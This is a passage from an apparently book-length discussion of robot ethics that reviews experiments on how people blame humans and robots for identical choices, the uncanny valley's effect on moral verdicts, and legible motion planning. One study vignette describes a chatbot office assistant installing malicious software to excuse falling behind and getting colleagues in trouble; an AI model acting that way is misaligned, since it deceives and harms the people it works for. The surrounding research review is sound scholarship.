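Replacing the care robot with a nurse would show whether the visitor objects because a robot made the choice. Psychologists have run many such comparisons with written scenarios. A human-robot asymmetry is a difference in how people judge a human and a robot for making the same choice in the same situation.

Much of this research uses a story set in a mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will soon hit a wall, killing them all. A repairman, or in the other version an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, and their colleagues introduced the story in 2015. It adapts the trolley problem, a philosophical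 puzzle about whether someone may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

HERA's tests would permit a robot to throw the switch. If the designer gives every life the same weight, the utilitarian test requires it, because one death is better than four. The principle of double effect also permits it, because the man's death is not a means to saving the others, who would survive even if the side rail were empty. Most people who read the story agree that throwing the switch is permissible, but that judgement does not determine whom they blame.

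### Permissible but blamed

The 2015 study consisted of two online experiments with 316 participants in all and measured permissibility, wrongness and blame separately. Participants generally thought a human was permitted to sacrifice the one miner, but they blamed him more for doing so than for standing by while four people died.

The story told readers how many people would die either way, so nobody in this experiment was missing a fact, and most of them didn't hold a principle that forbade the switch. Scanlon's distinction between permissibility and blame allows this combination of answers but doesn't fully explain it. The doctor in his example had a vicious motive, but the repairman's only apparent motive is to save four people. Perhaps readers feel that a decent person would find it almost impossible to send a train into a man, and they blame the repairman for being able to do it.

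Participants expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more for not doing so. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people thought the sacrifice wrong when a robot made it, and the robot received almost as much blame for refraining as for acting. Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice for a machine in doubt, but a robot that stopped here would get little credit for its caution.

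*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three more studies in which the asymmetry was sharper. People blamed robots more for inaction than for action, but humans more for action, although the result also depended on the robot's appearance.

### What survived

The 2015 results suggested that people apply different moral norms to robots. Later work by the same group mostly suggests otherwise, although the difference in blame has survived. In 2025 Malle, Scheutz and several colleagues published thirteen studies of such dilemmas in the journal *Cognition*. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises them as showing that people hold humans and robots to similar norms, but blame humans less than robots for choosing inaction.

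A comparison of Japan and the United States by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz fits this pattern. Participants' judgements of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot. But *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in both countries judged a robot more negatively than a human for inaction in particular.

Whether people expect the same of humans and robots also depends on the structure of the dilemma. Their expectations tend to converge when the victim's death is a side effect, as it is in the mine. They diverge when the agent can save the others only by using the victim as an instrument. Chen and Xie cite an experiment by Chu and Liu in which fewer people thought a human should make that kind of sacrifice than thought a robot should. HERA's version of double effect forbids it for both. Some people therefore seem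 to want a robot, but not a human, to do something that this principle forbids.

People may excuse the human repairman for doing nothing out of sympathy, because they can imagine standing at the switch, unable to bring themselves to kill a man. They have no such experience of being a repair robot. Sundvall and colleagues mention another possibility, which is that an idle robot makes people wonder why anyone gave it the job. The mine story alone can't easily separate leniency towards the human from disappointment in the robot, because both predict more blame for the idle robot.

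A military version of the experiment shows that people are not always lenient towards humans who refrain. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) used a story about a missile strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but would endanger a child. A human pilot or an artificial agent has orders to launch and either obeys or cancels the strike. Participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for both. They also blamed an artificial agent less than the pilot for cancelling.

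Malle and colleagues' explanation is that people less readily see artificial agents as part of social structures. A pilot has a commander to obey, which can lessen his blame for launching and increase it for cancelling. The repairman is under no orders, and people sympathise with him when he freezes. In both stories, observers adjust a human's blame to the pressures on him, and they seem to do this less for a machine. If that is right, people who would excuse a junior nurse for holding back because of her rules may not excuse a care robot for doing the same.

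The drone experiment also found no difference in how wrong people thought each decision was, whether a human or a machine made it. This makes sense if people judge wrongness and blame on different grounds. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, describe a study by Voiklis and colleagues that asked participants to justify their answers. They explained judgements of wrongness by pointing to consequences and prohibitions, which are the same whoever acts. They explained blame by pointing to the agent's thoughts, intentions and ability to choose, which are more open to doubt in a robot.

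### When readers remember the engineers

Chen and Xie gave the mine story to 1,002 adults in the United States in August 2025. One group judged the repairman and another the robot. A third group judged the same robot but also read that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last group judged whether the engineers were permitted to program the robot to switch the train and whether they should.

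| Whom participants judged | Switching is permissible | Switching should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the choice about equally permissible for the repairman and the plain robot, and the difference between the two on what should happen was not significant (p = 0.143). Mentioning the engineers lowered approval, most clearly on what should happen, where the engineers scored 13.4 percentage points below the plain robot (p = 0.001). The evidence was weaker on permissibility, where the plain robot scored 9.2 points above the programmed one (p = 0.029) and its lead over the engineers was just short of significant (p = 0.053). With this many comparisons, results so close to the threshold could easily change in a repeat of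 the experiment.

Still, the effect is interesting because even readers of the plain version presumably knew that every robot has programmers. Winfield and his colleagues defend ethical robots by saying that the machines embody their designers' intentions. If Chen and Xie are right, reminding the public of this could make the same action less acceptable.

They offer two explanations. The first is that engineers who program the choice set a policy for every future train and have plenty of time to think about it, whereas a repairman makes one terrible choice in an emergency. The second is that people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort participants' written reasons. The objection that robots lack moral agency was the main or secondary theme in 7.6% of the answers about the plain robot, 12.4% of those about the programmed robot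 and 5.6% of those about the engineers. This exploratory result fits the second explanation for the programmed robot. It does little to explain why people were strict with the engineers, so the worry about policy may matter more there.

Of the 333 participants who said switching the train was impermissible, 89 also said that it should happen. HERA has no verdict for an action that is forbidden but ought to be done anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. An observer who thinks this way might want the robot to throw the switch and also want somebody to be held responsible afterwards.

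### Whom should the lifeguard save?

The mine story has a weakness that critics have often pointed out in trolley problems. Saving more people always requires acting, while respecting the rule against killing always means doing nothing. If people disapprove of a robot that stands by, they may want it to save the greater number, or they may just want it to do something.

Sundvall and colleagues removed the option of doing nothing. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three end up in the sea, the boats drift far apart, and a lifeguard has time to reach only the drunk pair or the fisherman. Saving the pair would save more lives, but they caused the accident. The lifeguard is a human in some versions and a robot in others.

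In the first experiment, participants judged the robot, but not the human, more negatively for saving the two drunk boaters than for saving the fisherman. The researchers ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total, varying the descriptions of the robot and of the people in the water. The preference for a robot that saved the innocent man also appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. When the researchers made all the victims equally innocent or equally at fault, people instead judged the robot more favourably for saving two.

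Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people expect robots to follow the most prominent norm in a situation more strictly than humans, rather than simply to be utilitarian. When the choice is between a guilty pair and an innocent man, that norm is what the researchers call folk justice, which covers both protecting the innocent and leaving the guilty to their fate. When the victims are equal, the norm is to save as many as possible. Judgements of humans and robots differed most when the lifeguard violated the norm.

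A robot built to save the most lives would rescue the drunk boaters instead of the fisherman, and the people on the beach would think worse of it for doing so. A human lifeguard who followed the same rule would probably escape criticism, since *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people let human lifeguards make either choice.

The people on the beach are not obviously right. We do not usually want ambulance crews to ask who caused a crash before deciding whom to treat, and a robot that did so would have to establish guilt in seconds from whatever it could see. But two people who chose to drive a boat drunk may have a weaker claim to help than the man they hit. The experiment measures what people find acceptable, so it cannot show which of these views is correct.

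People seem to give human rescuers more freedom than robots, and the same may be true outside emergencies. Chen and Xie cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on allocating scarce resources, where an agent must choose between sharing fairly and producing the most benefit overall. People more often said that an AI should choose fairness than that a human should. The drone case is an exception, because people gave the machine more freedom to disobey than they gave the pilot.

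### Medicine by force

Of these experiments, the one closest to the nursing home corridor concerns a patient who refuses medication. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to judge a nurse, human or robot, who is ordered to medicate the patient by force and either obeys or refuses. According to Sundvall and colleagues, participants judged the robot more negatively than the human for using force, but at least as favourably as the human for refusing.

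*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* uses this result to argue against attributing the asymmetry to a general aversion to machines making moral decisions, which other research had found. Such an aversion should lower people's opinion of the robot nurse whichever choice it made, but they thought less of the robot only when it overrode the patient.

Blocking an old woman's path is much milder than medicating her by force, but it overrides her wishes in a similar way. The experiment gives some reason to expect that the visitor would accept this from a nurse but object if a robot did it, even after hearing about the water. In Moor's view, such an objection need not be prejudice.

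Much depends on why people judge the human and the robot differently. In later experiments on passive euthanasia, where doctors let a patient die by withholding or ending treatment, people under some conditions preferred a human doctor's decision to the same decision by an AI, partly because they believed the AI was less competent and partly because it had a limited ability to explain itself. A manufacturer could address both problems. If the visitor thinks a robot might mistake a polished tile for a puddle, a good safety record may reassure her, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only a person may overrule another person.

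### Who gets the blame for a crash

The results on driving are the most contradictory. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one experiment in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another experiment it cites, people judged the automated crash more harshly, blamed the automation and its designers more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

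Several studies have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. In an experiment by Hong, 248 people read about accidents in which the victim either survived or died. They consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and they assigned more blame for more severe accidents. Stuart and Kneer report two proposed explanations for results like this. People may forgive a human driver because they can imagine being one, or they may feel worse about harm that a machine causes.

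Research published in July 2025 again found harsher judgement of machines. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rated machine drivers as more blameworthy than human drivers for identical harm, as had human participants in earlier studies in the United States and China. The researchers then wrote a new crash scenario that was unlikely to be in the model's training data, and both people and language models again blamed the machine driver more.

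Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) had reported the opposite in *Who's to Blame?* the previous month. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about automated driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harmful outcome. Participants blamed an agent that had violated a norm more than one that had followed it, regardless of which was the machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, and this also held whichever agent was human.

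These results are probably compatible. Meier and colleagues built their stories around who had broken a norm, and a reader who knows this has less need to rely on general beliefs about how carefully humans and machines drive. Their participants also read about a human and a machine in the same story, which may encourage consistency, while somebody who reads only about a self-driving car has no human driver to compare it with. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. Both would matter for real crashes, where it can take months to establish who broke a rule and the public has usually made up its mind by then.

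Stuart and Kneer told 513 people about a human, a group or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. The harm occurred in half the stories. Judgements of wrongness and blame were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent, but people blamed artificial agents less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. This is strange if blame is supposed to reflect the damage, and it conflicts with Hong's finding about severe accidents. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone has been hurt, people sense that blaming the robot could let the responsible humans escape blame.

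If they are right, a low blame score for a robot may not mean that people found its action acceptable, because they may be angry at the company instead. A nursing home that surveyed visitors only about the robot could miss that anger.

Most of these driving studies ask people to judge what a driver did. When people are asked what a driver ought to do, they often give the same answer for human and machine drivers. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies of road-accident dilemmas with this result. Malle and Scheutz's group found a similar pattern in the mine dilemma, where people applied similar norms to the human and the robot but blamed them differently.

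### Judging all AIs by one

An observer's verdict on one machine may also affect her opinion of others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested this with a story about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In the immoral version, the assistant installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and gets colleagues into trouble. In the neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software and the day goes normally. Participants then rated both the assistant and its whole group on how likely they were to behave well or badly in other ways, such as by breaking the law, and on how much moral concern they deserved.

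In the first study, with 720 participants, people thought worse of chatbot assistants in general after reading about a bad chatbot, and worse of human assistants in general after reading about a bad human. The two effects did not differ significantly.

The second study had 684 participants. The researchers named the assistant Ezal, whether it was an AI or a human, and asked about AIs or humans in general. The bad AI still lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but the bad human no longer affected their opinion of all humans. Yet participants judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, reversing the result of the first study.

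Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as a more uniform group because AIs are outsiders. A more charitable explanation may be that people have met thousands of humans, so they learn almost nothing new about humanity from one malicious human assistant. They know far less about AIs, so one bad example is a larger share of what they know. Many machines also run identical software, so a fault in one care robot is good evidence of the same fault in every other robot of that model, which is never true of nurses. But it is much weaker evidence about a different company's delivery robot, and people in the second study extended their judgement to AIs of every kind.

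The assistant in this experiment really did something wrong. If the same thing happens when people only think a robot has done wrong, the visitor who mistakes the care robot for a bully may also come to distrust robots in other buildings, even ones that have never blocked anybody's path. Nobody there could clear up the misunderstanding, because they would not know it had happened.

### Written robots and real ones

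Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading short stories, and small changes in wording can alter the results. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* describes experiments in which participants at first rated a human higher on moral responsibility and intention when an action had bad consequences. The researchers then removed descriptions of the agent's state of mind and clarified the question about responsibility. After these changes, participants attributed more intention and praise for good consequences than for bad ones, to humans and robots alike. A phrase about what a robot "knew" or "wanted" can therefore influence the judgement that the experiment is meant to measure.

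The questions also depend on the assumption that blaming a robot makes sense. Stuart and Kneer report that across several of Malle's experiments, about 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming a robot. An average blame score therefore describes this majority better than it describes everyone who might meet the robot.

Few robots will face a runaway train, but the same conflict between saving some people and harming others can arise elsewhere. Scheutz and Malle give the example of a self-driving car that can hit a pedestrian, endanger its own driver or swerve into oncoming traffic. Researchers can use a written story to set up such a case precisely and without harming anyone, but the story leaves out most of what a witness would experience. Chen and Xie acknowledge that text cannot reproduce a robot's physical presence or voice, which earlier research has found to affect people's trust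 and moral judgements.

Meeting a robot in person may considerably change how people judge it. In one set of experiments, people interacted with a robot that admitted wrongdoing. Those who met it through online video were sometimes willing to punish it, but those who met it in a laboratory were unwilling to punish or blame it. This is only one comparison, and the robot's confession may have mattered as much as its presence. It does suggest that blame scores from written stories do not reliably predict what people will do when a robot is in front of them.

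Unlike a witness, readers of the mine story also know that the brakes have failed, that four people are on board and that the switch will save them. The stories are good for testing whether people hold robots to a different standard, because every reader has the same facts, but they are a poor guide to cases like the wet floor, where the trouble starts because the observer lacks a fact. Someone standing beside the side rail might see only a robot pull a lever and a train hit a man, and would have to guess the reason from how the robot looked and moved.

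## The robot's body: how looks change the verdict

The visitor might judge the care robot differently for blocking the resident's path if it had a different body. The same software could run in a waist-high cylinder on wheels, a plastic figure with a head and arms, or a machine with silicone skin and a nurse's uniform. Roboticists usually use "humanoid" for a robot like the plastic figure, which is clearly a machine, and "android" for one like the silicone figure, which is made to look as human as possible.

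### The uncanny valley

The best-known idea about robots' looks comes from Masahiro Mori, a roboticist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who published it in a Japanese journal in 1970. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation, plots people's affinity for an object against how human it looks. An industrial robot arm is near the origin because it looks little like a person and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the curve's first slope. Affinity keeps rising with human likeness until the object looks almost human, then falls below zero. This drop is the uncanny valley. The curve then climbs again, up to a healthy living person.

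Mori's main example is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. People take it for a real hand until they shake it and feel a cold, limp grip. He thought movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face so it could smile like a human, and its designer said that such a smile turns creepy at half speed. Mori advised designers to aim for only a moderate human likeness, or to choose a clearly nonhuman design, as makers of glasses do.

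His graph rested on his own experience and conjecture. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, later combined 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large effect, of about one standard deviation (g = 1.01). Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, included only studies in which people rated real robots, or images of them, on one standard questionnaire. Across the 49 studies, liking rose with human likeness at low to medium levels, but too few of the robots looked very human to show whether liking fell at higher levels.

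The two reviews probably differ partly because they covered different materials. Diel and colleagues also included computer-blended images and distorted faces, and the distorted faces produced the largest effect. So some almost-human images clearly repel people, but it is less certain that a particular android in a nursing home would. These studies measured how people feel about a robot, which may not determine how they judge its actions.

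### Four drawings of the same decision

In 2016, Malle and Scheutz varied the picture that accompanied the story of the runaway mine train. The 633 participants in their first experiment saw a drawing of a stationary AI, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a human repairman. The two robots had the same written description and differed only in the drawing. The agent either switched the train or let it run on. Half the participants read a neutral wording, while the other half read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong and then used a slider to rate how much blame the agent deserved.

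With neutral wording, people blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, and the mechanical robot more for doing nothing. They also blamed the humanoid more for acting, by 10.3 points, and the results for the AI were similar. When the wording drew attention to the victim, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared. Judgements of wrongness showed no such difference under either wording.

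A second experiment, with 941 participants, failed to replicate the result. People blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot. In a third, with 423 participants and only neutral wording, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute and dropping a heavy cart onto the track. The original pattern returned, though more weakly. These are the average blame scores for the human and the mechanical robot in the two experiments where the pattern appeared:

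| Agent in the picture | Blame for acting | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot, first experiment | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Human, third experiment | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot, third experiment | 33.6 | 38.7 |

Malle and Scheutz conclude that people treat a human-looking robot much as they treat a human. They suggest that a drawing of a mechanical-looking robot makes people think of a rational machine untroubled by guilt, and that people more easily forgive such a machine for sacrificing one life to save four. Liking doesn't explain the difference, because participants in the first experiment liked the two robots equally and rated them equally trustworthy and intelligent.

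The evidence for this conclusion is thin. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot's pattern differed significantly from the human's (p = 0.014) and the humanoid robot's did not, but this does not establish that the two robots differed from each other. The direct comparison between them was not significant (p = 0.11). In the third experiment, even the difference between the mechanical robot and the human was not significant (p = 0.08). Malle and Scheutz acknowledge the failed replication and say the underlying effect is small.

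### The moral uncanny valley

In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) tested whether an eerie appearance makes a robot's decisions seem less moral. They set up a laboratory in a public library in Espoo, Finland, where 150 people read three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The dilemmas were more brutal than the mine story and resembled the footbridge case, where the only way to stop a trolley is to push a man into its path.

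A picture beside each dilemma showed the agent as a healthy man, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. People in earlier tests had found Sonny somewhat creepy and iClooney very creepy. The agent either made the sacrifice or refused, and participants rated the decision from 1 (very immoral) to 7 (very moral).

People rated the decisions of Sonny and iClooney as less moral than those of the man and Asimo. The contrast between the two pairs was 1.37 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 2.51). In a second experiment, with 398 people online and four dilemmas, it was 0.81 (0.26 to 1.36). These figures appear to sum the two agents' scores in each pair, so the average gap would be about half as large, roughly 0.7 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. Participants in the online experiment also rated refusing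 as 1.1 points more moral than making the sacrifice, so the agent's decision mattered more than twice as much as its looks.

The man's decisions and Asimo's received similar ratings, so participants didn't simply object to robots making moral choices. But although iClooney is creepier than Sonny, its decisions did not score significantly lower. Laakasuo and colleagues accept that the cause may be uncertainty about whether the agent is a human or a robot. According to one theory of the uncanny valley, an object that could belong to either of two categories takes effort to classify, and people find that effort unpleasant.

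*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a 2023 follow-up, only partly supports the original finding. In the study, 624 people saw full-body photographs of a man or one of four robots. Averaged over both kinds of decision, appearance had no significant effect (p = 0.17), because its effects went in opposite directions. When the agent sacrificed someone, people rated the decision as less moral if it came from one of the two creepy robots than from the man or a pleasant-looking robot. When the agent refused to do so, they rated the creepy robots' decision as more moral. The original experiments had found no reliable reversal of this kind, and the researchers had not predicted one.

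The label "uncanny valley" also fits the new results less well, because a robot can evidently be creepy without looking nearly human. One of the two creepy robots was a very lifelike android, but the other, which contributed most to the effect, looked highly mechanical.

The researchers suggest that the verdict depends on how moral people expect an agent to be. Participants had rated each agent's morality before reading the dilemmas, placing the man highest and the android lowest. When the android sacrificed someone, its decision scored about as well as they had expected. The man's decision to sacrifice someone scored higher than the android's but fell furthest below expectations. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation needs testing in a new experiment.

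A second study in the same article, with 221 library visitors, used computer-made faces that ranged from robot to human. It found no effect of appearance (contrast 0.14, interval −0.53 to 0.82). Those faces had not produced an ordinary uncanny valley in earlier research, so the result suggests that a picture has to look eerie, not just part human and part robot, to affect the verdict.

### Why the results seem to conflict

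People blamed Malle and Scheutz's humanoid in the same pattern as a human, but they judged Laakasuo and colleagues' human-like robots more harshly than the man. Malle and Scheutz's 2016 study used artists' sketches of whole figures, whereas Laakasuo and colleagues' 2021 experiments focused on realistic faces, which produce a stronger uncanny valley than bodies do. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* cites a 2023 personal communication from Malle that artistic depictions of robots don't seem to work and photographs do. The 2016 humanoid may never have looked eerie, which would place it with Asimo on the first hill of Mori's curve rather than with Sonny in the valley.

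The experiments also measured different things. Malle and Scheutz looked for a change in the balance of blame between acting and doing nothing. Laakasuo and colleagues asked how moral the decision was and averaged the ratings over both choices. A robot could show the same pattern of blame as a human and still be rated less moral whichever choice it made, so both findings could be true of the same robot.

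*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* puts more weight on the difference between the dilemmas than on the difference between blame and moral quality, because those two measures often give similar results. Switching a train is impersonal, while in the harsher stories the agent is directly involved in the killing. This difference may well matter, but so could the choice of measure. In Malle and Scheutz's experiments, the agent affected how much people blamed it, but not their judgements of wrongness. Showing the same photographs with both kinds of dilemma, and asking about both blame and wrongness, would help to separate these explanations.

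### Seeing a mind and assigning blame

A robot's body might affect blame by making people think the robot has a mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes the features a designer builds into a robot from the human qualities an observer attributes to it. In general, people attribute more of these qualities to robots that look more human. Psychologists often sort the qualities into agency (the capacity to think, plan and intend) and experience (the capacity to feel).

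In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo tested whether seeing a mind in an AI changes who is blamed when it does something wrong. The article opens with a case from 2020. The first list for COVID-19 vaccines at Stanford's medical centre included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors, but also some administrators and remote workers. The leadership apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms".

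In Joo's first study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, including one in which a photo service labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. On average, they assigned 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind people perceived in the AI was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.

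The other two studies varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. In one, with 163 participants, half the stories introduced the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. People blamed Tay more than an AI without a name or hobbies, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not blame the company less. In the last study, 101 people again divided 100% of the responsibility, this time for showing violent videos to a three-year-old. They assigned more of it to the AI and less to the company when the AI had a name, a guitar and the ability to make intentional decisions. Both effects were barely significant, on one-sided tests.

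Joo treats the company's smaller share of responsibility as a sign that AI could become a scapegoat. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra responsibility for the AI had to come from another party. Where participants could blame each party freely, giving Tay hobbies did not reduce the blame on the company. The studies therefore give fairly good evidence that seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more, and weaker evidence that it makes them blame the AI's makers less. A fixed total is sometimes realistic, since a court that apportions damages also divides a fixed sum, although it could not collect any of it from Tay.

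It is also unclear how far these findings apply to bodies, because Joo used descriptions, not pictures. In the 2023 photograph study, the effect of appearance changed little after controlling for how much mind people saw in each agent. People may also attribute a good deal of mind to any robot that acts by itself. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that people expect more human-like explanations from a household robot that looks more human, but expect fairly human-like explanations whatever it looks like. The visitor could therefore suspect the robot of wanting to annoy her aunt even if it were a cylinder on wheels.

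### The same answer for every casing

None of this affects a permissibility test. The HERA model of the corridor does not include the robot's appearance, so its verdict on blocking the resident is the same whether the robot is a cylinder or an android.

A robot's body belongs in the calculation when it changes what happens. A heavy machine might knock the resident over, and a lifelike face might startle her into stepping backwards. A designer can include these effects, and the verdict may then rightly change. In the picture experiments, however, the deaths were the same whichever agent people saw.

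It would be odd to remove the mismatch by making permissibility depend on looks as well. A rule that let a robot sacrifice someone only if the robot's face was pleasant enough would be hard to defend. Observers have some excuse for letting looks influence how much they blame an agent, because its appearance is a clue, if a poor one, to what sort of agent it is. That excuse is weaker in the experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, who asked about the decision itself. Participants already knew what the agent had chosen, and its face added nothing relevant.

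The effect makes it risky to assume people will judge one robot as they judged another. A nursing home might find that visitors accept being blocked by a cylindrical robot on wheels, then buy an android with identical software and get complaints. Similarly, a robot that learned its ethics from people's ratings of Sonny's decisions would learn slightly harsher standards than one that learned from ratings of Asimo's, even though the decisions were the same.

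### Choosing a body for leniency

Every robot needs a body, so designers cannot avoid influencing observers. Many of their choices are harmless. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, interprets Mori as holding that only humanoid robots evoke affinity without risking eeriness, and a designer who follows this advice may avoid frightening residents. A manufacturer's choice of body is more troubling if the aim is to make people forgive the robot more easily.

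The manufacturer might not succeed. If Malle and Scheutz are right, a mechanical body attracts relatively less blame for stepping in, and a humanoid one relatively less for holding back, but a care robot has to do both, depending on the situation. Rank may matter as well as looks, since *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports its title finding for human-like agents in junior roles. Appearance also sometimes has no detectable effect on what people say they would do. *When a feature becomes a bug* (Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues, 2026) asked 519 people whether they would reset a faulty home robot that begged them not to erase its memories. Their willingness did not depend on whether its face looked human, robotic or ambiguous.

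There would be reasons not to design a robot's looks to influence people's verdicts, even if it worked. Malle and Scheutz warn that if a robot looks as though it has abilities it lacks, people will eventually mispredict what it does. They worry most about people overestimating a robot's moral faculties where lives are at stake. Manufacturers also have a conflict of interest. Chen and Xie's participants approved less of the robot's choice when the story mentioned the engineers who had programmed it, so a company may prefer a robot that seems to act on its own.

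One way to judge such a choice is to ask whether the company could explain it to the people it affects. A company can tell residents that it left off the silicone skin to avoid frightening them, and the design will work just as well. It could hardly tell them that it gave the robot a friendly face so that they would blame the robot instead of the company. Whatever the robot looks like, the company can print its name and telephone number on the casing to help complaints reach the right people.

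## Movement that shows what the robot is about to do

A robot's body stays the same, but its software can choose each movement, and people guess what the robot is trying to do from how it moves. Motion planners compute a robot's path to its goal. Most look for a path that is short, smooth and free of collisions, but some also calculate what a person watching will believe. The permissibility calculations for the corridor left out the visitor, so these planners may supply a missing part.

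Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who doesn't know a robot's goal can infer it from the robot's behaviour. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes this from predictability, which is how well the robot's motion matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal.

Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table and two objects are left. The sooner the person can tell which one the robot is reaching for, the sooner she can take the other. If she already knows, she expects the robot to reach straight for it. If she doesn't, the robot may do better to swing its hand well clear of the other object, even though that looks less natural. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their prediction that moving as a person expects can conflict with making the goal clear early.

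### How an observer guesses the goal

The model of the observer rests on the principle of rational action, an idea from psychology that people expect others to act efficiently. Someone who sees a hand moving looks for a goal that the movement would reach efficiently. The planner therefore scores every path for inefficiency, for example by its length. The less efficient the path so far would be for a particular goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

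Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, write the probability of a goal, given the path so far, as proportional to

P(goal) × e^(−cost so far − cheapest remaining cost) / e^(−cheapest cost from the start)

Here P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when we compare goals. That leaves how much the robot's movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching each goal.

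The legibility score is an average of the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = sum of [P(true goal at time *t*) × (*T* − *t*)] / sum of (*T* − *t*)

*T* is how long the movement takes, so the weight shrinks steadily to zero as the robot arrives. A correct guess is of little use if it comes just before the hand closes on the object.

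For example, a robot hand is 50 cm from each of two cups, which stand 60 cm apart, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. The robot will pick up the right-hand cup, but the observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely. Every 10 cm the hand travels adds a penalty of 1. The reach takes four seconds, and we check the observer's belief after one, two and three seconds, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. On the direct path, the hand moves straight to the cup at a steady speed. On the exaggerated path, it moves diagonally until it is directly in front of the correct cup, then goes straight forward.

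After one second on the direct path, the hand is 12.5 cm closer to the right-hand cup and 2 cm closer to the left-hand one. This 10.5 cm difference makes the right-hand cup e^1.05, or about 2.9, times as likely as the other, with a probability of 0.74. On the exaggerated path, the hand is 16.5 cm closer to the right-hand cup and 4 cm further from the left-hand one. This makes the right-hand cup about 7.8 times as likely as the other, with a probability of 0.89.

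| | After 1 s (weight 3) | After 2 s (weight 2) | After 3 s (weight 1) | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The exaggerated path is more legible, but it is 56 cm long instead of 50.

The result depends on the cost function matching what people regard as efficient. That is plausible for a dot on a screen, where people expect straight lines. For an arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa admit that they don't know what movement people expect, and their earlier studies suggested that observers differ in what they consider efficient for a robot.

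### When exaggeration stops helping

A planner that only maximises the legibility score will widen the arm's swing without limit, because every extra centimetre to the right makes the left-hand cup seem a little less likely to be the target. At some point, a person watching would wonder whether the arm was broken instead of which cup it was reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost, which limits how much the planner can exaggerate the movement.

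To find out where the cap should be, the researchers recruited 320 people online and kept the answers of 297. Each person watched a slow video of a dot heading for one of two goals and stopped it as soon as they felt confident which goal it was. Earlier correct answers scored more. The dot's path had seven versions, ranging from a direct route to a very wide detour.

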